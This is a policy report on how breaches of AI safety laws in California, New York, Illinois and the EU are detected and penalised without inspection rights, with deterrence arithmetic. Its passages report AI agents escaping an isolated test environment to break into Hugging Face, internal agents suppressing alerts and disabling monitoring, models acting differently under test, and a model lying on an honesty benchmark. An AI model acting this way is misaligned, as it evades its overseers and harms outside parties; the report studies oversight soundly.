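# Penalties for breaching AI safety duties when regulators do not inspect

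## What AI developers owe and who can punish a breach

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For some years these companies addressed the gravest risks of their models, such as helping somebody build a biological weapon, through public promises they could withdraw. Since 2024, legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have turned some of those promises into law. A safety duty is a legal obligation on a developer to disclose something, follow a process, or keep a risk below a limit. A breach is a failure to meet a safety duty, whether or not harm follows. A sanction (or penalty) is a loss that an authority imposes on the developer, or on a person within it, because of a breach.

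Evidence of a breach is hard to get because outsiders cannot see the tests a company runs before a release, the protection around its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run) or the models its staff use before the public does. Most of the new laws give officials no right to go in and inspect. How much that matters depends on the developer's exact duties.

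### Three kinds of duty

The simplest duty is to disclose. California's SB 53 (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit severe risks. It also requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents to the state. Anyone can check online whether a framework is missing, but a missing incident report is harder to notice because the state relies on the report to learn of the incident.

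Some duties govern a developer's conduct by requiring it to follow a process. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published, and Illinois's SB 315 requires it to commission a yearly audit. The framework duty is unusual because the company writes the rule that binds it. SB 53 lists ten topics that the framework must cover, from thresholds for dangerous capabilities to the security of unreleased weights, but sets no maximum level of risk. The company may also change its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. A precise framework therefore exposes the company to more risk of penalties than a vague one, which is hard to breach. New York's wording discourages vagueness slightly, since the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches"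 them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the two framework duties as identical, and courts may never give the difference any weight.

A duty to achieve a result forbids an outcome, however careful the company was. The clearest example is a ban in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that never took effect. The Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited deploying a model where that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it that December on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), replaces the original article with a text that omits the ban. California's SB 1047 contained a similar prohibition, but the governor vetoed the bill in September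 2024.

SB 53 therefore contains no duty of this kind, nor does the amended RAISE Act, and law firms' summaries of the Illinois act list none. The closest duty in force is in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of the most powerful models to mitigate systemic risks and ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity. To punish a breach, an authority has to show how dangerous the model was or how weak the security was, and the company's own documents will rarely be enough to prove either.

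### Who owes what to whom

The state laws follow one template. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Illinois act closely tracks these definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

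| Law | Applies from | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
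| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The Commission's AI Office |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Illinois deadlines come from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), published after Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives Illinois 15 days, but its analysis stops in June, before the signing.

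Most of these duties are backed by fines, but few public bodies can punish a breach. In California only the Attorney General can sue. New York also leaves the main breaches to its Attorney General and gives private parties no right to sue, though its new office can itself penalise a developer that fails to file a disclosure statement, a registration form that lists owners and contacts. Under the shared template, the Attorney General would also sue in Illinois. In the European Union, only the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models.

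SB 53 and the RAISE Act require smaller frontier developers, as well as large ones, to report incidents and to publish a short transparency report with each new model. But the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to *large* frontier developers, so a start-up below the revenue threshold that hides an incident breaks the law without facing a civil penalty under either statute.

The duty to report is also narrower than it sounds. In California and New York, theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

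Whether the state laws cover a developer depends on its training compute, which the developer knows best. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, CSIS found three models above 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. By that count, SB 53 would bind two companies. This is probably an undercount, because developers seldom publish their training compute and the statutory total includes reinforcement learning and other work after the original run. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify who meets the law's definitions when it reviews them each year.

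The EU's rules cover more developers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have technical documentation and a copyright policy, unless an exemption applies. Providers must also evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations or the Commission designates it as posing a systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice explains in more detail how to meet these duties. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

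### Whether the state laws will last

Congress could displace the state laws through preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, but it had not done so by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the main attempts of the past year as an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute". The December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

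Federal proposals have become more favourable to state AI laws. A discussion draft of June 2026 would have restricted state laws on model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Those areas make up most of the state template, but the wording does not make clear whether an act already signed counts as new. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would instead preserve state laws more protective than the federal one (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The full text has not yet been released, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes as of *November 2026 US Tech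 Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). For now the state duties stand, and those of New York and Illinois are due to begin on 1 January 2027.

### Who can go in and look

In an inspection, officials exercise a legal right to examine a developer's premises, records, computers or unreleased models. Inspection is easily confused with monitoring and verification, which are weaker. Monitoring means continually collecting information that may reveal a breach. Verification means checking whether a developer's claim to have met a duty is true, which either a state or a private auditor can do. California's Office of Emergency Services does monitoring. Large developers send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. In New York, the state office must agree to the alternative schedule.

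The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release. The executive order of June 2026 on early government access to models likewise created only a voluntary framework, as CSIS notes. Officials may learn a lot this way, but these arrangements give them no right to inspect, so a company can decline.

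Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act gives any official a right to enter a laboratory, open its files or run an unreleased model. Both let a company redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes but require it to keep the unredacted information for five years. Neither names anyone who may ask to see that information. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have let New York's Attorney General read the unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The new office can write rules and add reporting requirements, so it may restore some of that access. Attorneys general also have general powers to subpoena documents, but they first need grounds to investigate.

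Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model under Article 91 of the AI Act. Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to assess compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through an API, the interface other software uses to query a model, or through other technical means, including source code. The Commission can fine a provider for refusal alone.

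Article 92 allows inspection of the model but hardly of the laboratory, since it contains no right to enter premises. These duties apply to models on the EU market, so it is doubtful at best that they cover a model a company uses only in-house.

American states lack the legal power to inspect partly by choice. Earlier versions of New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 required third-party evaluation, but the requirement was removed from both before enactment, in New York after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition". Legislators who would not require private evaluation were unlikely to authorize state inspections. Illinois kept its requirement for an annual independent compliance audit of large frontier developers, the first in any US law according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

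A legal right to inspect would not help much without people able to use it. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. They also say the law empowers public bodies to verify industry's claims. That seems overstated, because the law lets officials receive reports, review them and sue, but gives them no specific means of checking the claims. Europe's Code of Practice also allows for a shortage of experts by excusing a company from using an outside evaluator if it cannot find a qualified one.

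Secrecy is another obstacle, though a reasonable one up to a point, because each additional person with access to unreleased weights or security plans increases the risk of a leak. SB 53 restricts who inside the Office of Emergency Services may read reports on internal use and exempts those reports from public records requests.

Inspection is harder when the developer is abroad. The RAISE Act covers any frontier model that operates even partly in New York, so on paper it can bind a developer in Hangzhou, but New York's officials have no authority to enter offices there. The EU requires most providers from outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it. This gives the Commission a contact within the EU, but the provider's computers remain abroad.

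### The White House accord

Some commitments carry no legal penalty. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit (2026) in *'Robust Internal Control'*, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so its commitments are not strictly safety duties. A signatory that skips the audit risks bad press and the President's disapproval.

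State law may still give the accord some force indirectly. SB 53 requires a company to comply with any of its commitments that it copies into its published framework. The act also bans materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claims to have kept its commitments may violate the act, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

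### The penalties, from easiest to hardest to undo

Some of these penalties are already law, while others exist for AI only as proposals.

1. **Fines.** If a court overturns one, the state can pay the money back.
2. **Penalties for silence, false statements and missing proof.** Late disclosure can cure silence, but a finding that a company lied tends to stick.
3. **Orders to suspend or withdraw a model.** An authority can lift the order in a day, though the lost months of sales do not come back.
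4. **Loss of computing power and customers.** By the time a ban ends, suppliers may have sold the capacity to someone else and customers may have moved.
5. **Control transfer.** This is an order that moves the power to run, change or shut down a system from its developer to someone else, for instance a receiver, a person or body that a court or authority appoints to run a company or asset in place of its owners or managers. The developer may get the system back, but the new controller will not forget what it learned.
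6. **Deletion of a model.** Unless a copy survives, only a new training run can replace it.

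## How a breach comes to light without inspection

No authority can impose these penalties until somebody finds a breach and can prove it. Without inspection, the evidence has to come from one of seven other sources, few of which provide it quickly.

| Source of evidence | Duties it can check | When the evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own reports | Disclosure and process; results only as far as the developer admits them | Days after an incident; every three months for internal use |
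| Comparison of the framework with conduct | Disclosure and process | Days or weeks after a release |
| Outside tests of released models | Results, and some process | Days to months after a release |
| Whistleblowers | All three | Any time, often after years |
| Third-party audits | Mainly process and disclosure | Once a year |
| Records of cloud and chip suppliers | Mostly whether the law covers the developer at all | During training, if anybody asks |
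| Harm to outsiders | Results | After the harm |

### The developer's own reports

A developer's incident report costs the state little and is usually true, since few companies would invent an embarrassing accident. The errors lie in what companies leave out. The company decides whether an event meets the legal definition, and often how dangerous its own model is. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result.

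SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, as the law firm O'Melveny notes, but outsiders seldom know of one before the company does.

Even an honest company can lawfully leave many safety incidents unreported. OpenAI told California's Attorney General that it had lost control of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) more than 80 times during testing, according to the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The company counted these cases itself, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control only if it results in death or bodily injury, so most of these cases were probably never reportable.

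Air pollution data from China suggest how inaccurate self-reported figures can be. Local officials used to report readings from monitoring stations, and their superiors judged them partly on the results. The central government then automated the stations, on different dates in different cities. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from just before and just after the switch at 654 stations. Reported concentrations of PM10, a measure of airborne particles, rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher, while satellite measurements showed no such jump. If the automatic readings were right, the earlier figures had understated pollution by about a quarter.

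An AI developer could similarly send regulators automatic records of its training runs or security alerts, which staff could not edit first. But somebody would still have to judge whether an agent's odd behaviour was a loss of control, whereas a particle count has an agreed meaning.

### Comparing the framework with the conduct

Anyone can compare a company's safety framework with what it publishes about a new model and look for promises it did not keep. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog for which Gallagher writes, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 on this basis.

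The February 2026 complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had released the week before. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by risk. The Midas Project relied on that framework and on the safety report OpenAI published with the model. It argued that a "high" rating required special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI wrote in the report's introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards". According to Gallagher, it conceded on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

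Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute measures.

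The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous either. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

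Public documents alone cannot settle this dispute. They come close to proving a breach if the Midas Project's reading of the framework is correct. If OpenAI's reading is correct, the case depends on how autonomous the model was, and OpenAI holds the best evidence of that.

The September complaint is simpler. In May OpenAI had published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet SB 53. Its contents page lists risk tiers for four dangers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for all four dangers and assigning it a tier from one to three for each.

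The Midas Project looked for those tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and found none. OpenAI had rated the models under the older Preparedness Framework. In the safety report for Astra, OpenAI (2026) rates that model "Critical" for cybersecurity, but the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no category for loss of control.

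OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. This response does not explain the missing tiers. OpenAI may have assigned them privately, but SB 53 also requires a large developer, when it releases a new frontier model, to publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework. So unless a court decides the older ratings are good enough, OpenAI either skipped the assessments or left them out of its summaries.

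Neither complaint is known to have led to a case. The Attorney General sued OpenAI in November, but over the Hugging Face break-in described below. The state alleges in that lawsuit that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This is close to the Midas Project's argument, but the state uses it to argue that the company misled the public.

This method misses conduct that a company's binding commitments don't cover. Gallagher writes that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The more detailed commitments stayed in a voluntary policy, so a watchdog comparing Anthropic's conduct with the binding document would find few breaches.

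### Testing released models from outside

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can measure what it does. Measurement is the most direct way to check whether a developer has met a duty to achieve a result, so it is more useful under the EU's rules than under the state laws, which contain almost no such duties. It can also expose a broken process.

In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a coding model. Anyone with access to the model could have repeated the test, although only xAI could say what its exception was meant to cover.

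Google's case is less clear. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 an updated "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluation of the older model applied, then that it had also run additional evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think users had already been using that model. She may be right, but the higher score does not prove it, because a company can also raise scores by letting the same model compute for longer before it answers.

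Outside tests miss real dangers more often than they report dangers that don't exist. A tester with little time may not find an ability that a determined attacker would, and some models behave differently when they appear to be under test. Companies can also close the accounts of testers who break their terms of use. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend legal safe harbours for outside evaluators, partly because they expect these evaluators to reveal more than developers disclose.

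### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal a breach of any duty, including one involving a model the public has never seen. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined cases from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries, drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 87% seemed to act partly for moral reasons.

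Between 57% and 67% of the 30 people suffered retaliation (the range allows for cases with missing information). Employers unjustly dismissed 20% to 30% of the group, and four people received death threats.

At least two-thirds of these people made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, half of them to somebody inside the organisation. Yet where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it lasted a median of three years, in which time an AI company can release several generations of models.

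The sample is small and skewed. It contains only famous, successful reports, so it cannot show how many people saw something and kept quiet. Only 13% of these whistleblowers sought anonymity, but as Beri and Baker acknowledge, people who stay anonymous seldom become famous.

They make ten proposals for an AI whistleblower programme. It should pay informants a share of the penalty, and penalties should exceed what a company gains by breaking the law. The law should forbid retaliation and offer witness protection against violent threats. Informants should be able to report anonymously, to an office with good enough cybersecurity to protect their names. The office should also have enough staff, publicity, public endorsements that build trust, and an advice service for people unsure whether they have seen a violation.

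Staffing matters because most tips do not lead to a penalty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty, received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and paid awards to 47 people. The same percentages of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be $100,000 to $300,000, which is not much for a senior researcher who may never work at a leading laboratory again.

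SB 53 does not pay informants. It protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the Attorney General, federal authorities or people with authority inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. An engineer elsewhere in the company who discovers a breach has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations. New York's general whistleblower law also protects former employees and contractors.

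Federal protection for whistleblowers depends on what they report. The Dodd-Frank Act protects and rewards people who tell the SEC about securities violations, so it helps an AI employee only if the company misled investors. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would forbid retaliation against workers who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations.

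### Third-party audits

In a third-party audit, a private body independent of the developer checks the developer's compliance. Auditors can read internal records that outsiders never see, so audits are a good way to check whether a company followed its own process. Of the three states, only Illinois will require them, though SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. A yearly audit may not find a breach until many months after the model went on sale.

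An auditor's honesty depends heavily on who pays. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories had to submit audits of their emissions, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat a sample of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy.

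Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates. Independent measurements indicated that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell exactly how much each change contributed.

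For AI, the repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy. An engineer can go back to a chimney, but repeating an AI audit requires access to the same model, often before its release, and to the same internal records. That comes close to inspection, even if a private firm does it. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would be much easier to copy.

AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would create a state registry where AI auditors would enrol before carrying out audits that state law requires, and a way to report their misconduct. That would help the state exclude dishonest auditors, but a company could still choose the most lenient auditor on the registry. The bill would also do little to enforce SB 53, which requires no audit.

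Gallagher's objection is that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its thin compliance framework would probably find that it had. Audits can reveal that a company has broken its commitments, but they cannot strengthen weak ones.

### Records of cloud and chip suppliers

Training a frontier model takes so much computing that a supplier can hardly overlook it. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at 40% of that speed, roughly 29,000 H100s would take 100 days to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which the state laws apply. Sales records and cloud bills could therefore reveal a company that falsely claims to be below the threshold.

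Computing bills reveal little about whether a company complies with its safety duties. They do not show which dangers it tested for, or even whether it was training a model or serving customers, so a heavy user may look like a frontier developer when it is not. A developer can also divide its work among several suppliers, and companies such as Google own their data centres, so no outside cloud provider sees the work. Some suppliers have invested in the developers they serve, which gives them a reason not to ask questions.

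California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers buying enough capacity to train a model the bill covered. SB 53 contains no such rule, so the Attorney General would have to subpoena a supplier's records.

### When a victim notices

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Agents running on the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for others. The attack lasted about two and a half days, from 11 to 13 July, and hundreds of agents took part.

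Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the break-in and disclosed it on 16 July. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only days later, after Hugging Face told it of the attack. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly the next day, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) recounts.

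OpenAI identified the source of the attack nine days after it began. Hugging Face could see damage in its own systems, but OpenAI held the records of what its agents had been doing. The case might have gone unsolved if OpenAI had kept poorer records or been less willing to publish what it found. The state alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks.

Victims are usually right that something happened to them, but they can blame the wrong party, and harm alone does not prove a breach, because a careful company can have an accident. It is also doubtful that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in as a critical safety incident. No death or injury is known to have followed, and the damage was far below the 50 deaths or serious injuries, or the $1 billion in losses, that the act treats as catastrophic.

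California has used older laws instead. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, and his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena around the start of October, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a considerable number of people. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as misleading ones, so it can apply to breaches of other statutes. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

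The subpoena does not seem to have produced much. The complaint describes OpenAI's response as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) notes that the office has meanwhile asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

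A lawsuit gives the state a stronger tool: discovery, in which a court can compel each side to hand over evidence. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. But a settlement could end discovery before the public learns much. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident as evidence.

### Models that never leave the company

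Unreleased models are the hardest to check, although the law covers them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include risk from developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it. But outsiders cannot test a model without access to it, and a company does not have to publish a safety report on a model until it releases that model. A chip supplier may see that its chips are in use without knowing what they are used for. An auditor can examine unreleased models only if the terms of the audit include them.

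Without inspections, regulators must rely on the company's own reports, its staff and its victims to learn of a breach. The reports depend on internal monitoring, which may fail. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. A company whose monitoring has failed may sincerely report that nothing went wrong. Its staff may know of the breach, but so few people work with an unreleased model that the company could probably guess who had reported it.

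Victims can notice a breach only when its effects reach outside the company. If OpenAI's agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, Hugging Face would have had nothing to discover. There is no victim at all when a company protects an unreleased model's weights poorly but nobody has stolen them yet, or when staff use a dangerous model every day without an accident. These breaches are worth finding before they cause harm, but at present outsiders are likely to hear of them only from an employee.

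### How much one warning sign proves

Suppose 5% of developers are in breach of a duty, and a signal, such as a gap between a framework and a safety report, flags 80% of those in breach and 10% of those that comply. Among 1,000 developers, the signal would flag 40 of the 50 in breach and 95 of the 950 that comply. About 30% of the 135 flagged developers would be in breach.

There are far fewer than 1,000 frontier developers, and nobody knows the real rates, but the same arithmetic applies to a single company. A 30% chance of a breach is six times the starting figure. That is easily enough to justify demanding documents but not deleting a model, because about seven times in ten the authority would destroy the property of a company that had complied.

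A developer flagged by two signals is much more likely to be in breach than one flagged by a single signal, provided the signals' errors are independent. If the second signal is as accurate as the first, about 77% of the developers flagged by both are in breach. Two watchdogs who read the same safety report do not count as two signals, because one badly worded page could mislead both. An employee's account or a supplier's records would add much more than a second reading of the report.

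## How large a penalty must be when detection is uncertain

Without inspection, a company that breaks a safety duty has a fair chance of getting away with it, so the penalty has to be large enough to make up for the breaches that nobody catches. Economists usually calculate how large with a method from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). The essay assumes that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from using their time and money on something else.

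### The basic rule

Call the gain from a breach g, the penalty F and the detection probability p, meaning the chance that an authority finds the breach, proves it and punishes it. A developer that commits the breach keeps g and loses F with probability p, so on average it ends up ahead by g − p × F. If it cares only about that average, it will comply when

p × F ≥ g

The smallest penalty that deters is therefore g / p. If authorities punish a breach one time in ten, the penalty has to be ten times the gain.

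The detection probability, p, is often lower than it looks because it is the product of several probabilities. If an authority learns of half of all breaches, can prove half of those, and obtains a penalty in 40% of the cases it can prove, p is only 10%.

Suppose a company would gain $50 million by releasing a model a few weeks early, without the tests its safety framework requires. The table compares three penalties for that breach and for one that would gain $500 million. Both amounts are hypothetical.

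| Penalty | F | p needed to deter a $50 million gain | p needed to deter a $500 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine with a $1 million cap | $1 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| Daily fine, after 30 days | $90 million | About 56% | Cannot deter |
| 3% of a $20 billion turnover | $600 million | About 8% | About 83% |

The $1 million cap is California's maximum for one violation of SB 53. Even if punishment were certain, the company would be $49 million better off. The state could deter the company only if it could count the early release as at least 50 separate violations. The 3% fine is the EU's maximum for large providers of general-purpose models.

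F stands for everything the company loses, including customers who leave after bad publicity, so a $1 million fine may cost it more than $1 million. But F includes only losses the company actually incurs. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, point out that settlements weaken deterrence, since a company settles only when that costs it less than a trial. If the company settled the $600 million case for $200 million, the detection probability needed to deter the $50 million breach would rise from about 8% to 25%.

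The rule also assumes that the company is risk neutral, meaning that it sees no difference between losing $60 million for certain and a 10% chance of losing $600 million. Becker showed that an offender who dislikes risk responds more to a larger penalty, while one who likes risk responds more to a higher chance of punishment. A rich company with many shareholders may be close to risk neutral. A start-up that expects to fail unless its next model succeeds behaves more as if it likes risk, because it has little left to lose if it is fined.

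### When authorities punish the wrong company

Authorities that work from weak evidence will sometimes punish a developer that complied. Let p1 be the chance of punishment for a developer in breach and p0 the chance for one that complies. The first developer can expect g − p1 × F, and the second can expect a loss of p0 × F. A breach stops being worthwhile when

(p1 − p0) × F ≥ g

A fine therefore deters only to the extent that breaching raises the chance of punishment. With p1 at 10%, p0 at 4% and F at $600 million, breaching adds $36 million to a developer's expected fine, which is too little to deter the $50 million breach. If compliant developers were never punished, the same fine would add $60 million, which would be enough. The authority could instead raise the fine to about $833 million, but every compliant developer would then face an expected loss of about $33 million.

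*The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974) also argues that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because obeying the law then gives people less protection from punishment. Requiring more careful proof can therefore improve deterrence even if a few more guilty companies escape. If it cut the chance of fining a guilty company (p1) from 10% to 9% and the chance of fining an innocent one (p0) from 4% to 0.5%, the $600 million fine would make breaching the duty $51 million more expensive on average than complying, just enough to stop the breach.

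Deterrence and fairness can still conflict. The warning sign in the earlier example flags 80% of developers in breach and 10% of those that comply. If an authority fined every flagged developer $600 million, a breach would add $420 million to a company's expected penalty, more than eight times the gain. Yet at the breach rate in that example, about seven in ten fines would fall on companies that had complied. If the threat of a fine prevented every breach, all the fines would fall on compliant companies.

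No court should accept mistaken punishment. Polinsky and Shavell note that it also drives people out of useful activities and makes others spend too much on precautions. An AI developer can protect itself more cheaply by writing a vaguer safety framework.

### Discounts for companies that report themselves

An authority that cannot inspect has a strong interest in getting developers to confess. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when an offender will do so. Suppose that a developer which reports its own breach pays a certain penalty r, while one that stays silent risks F with probability p. The developer will report if

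r ≤ p × F

With a 10% detection probability and a $600 million fine, a company that has committed a breach will report it if doing so costs at most $60 million. Setting the penalty for reporting at exactly $60 million, a 90% discount, does not weaken deterrence, because a company planning the breach expects to lose $60 million whether it confesses or not. The authority saves the cost of investigating companies that come forward, and it learns of the problem sooner, when it may still be possible to limit the damage.

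The discount can be too generous. If r were $10 million, the company could release the model early, report itself the same day and keep $40 million. To deter the breach and still encourage self-reporting, r has to be between the $50 million gain and the $60 million expected penalty. If p falls below about 8%, no value of r does both, because any penalty low enough to encourage self-reporting also leaves the breach profitable.

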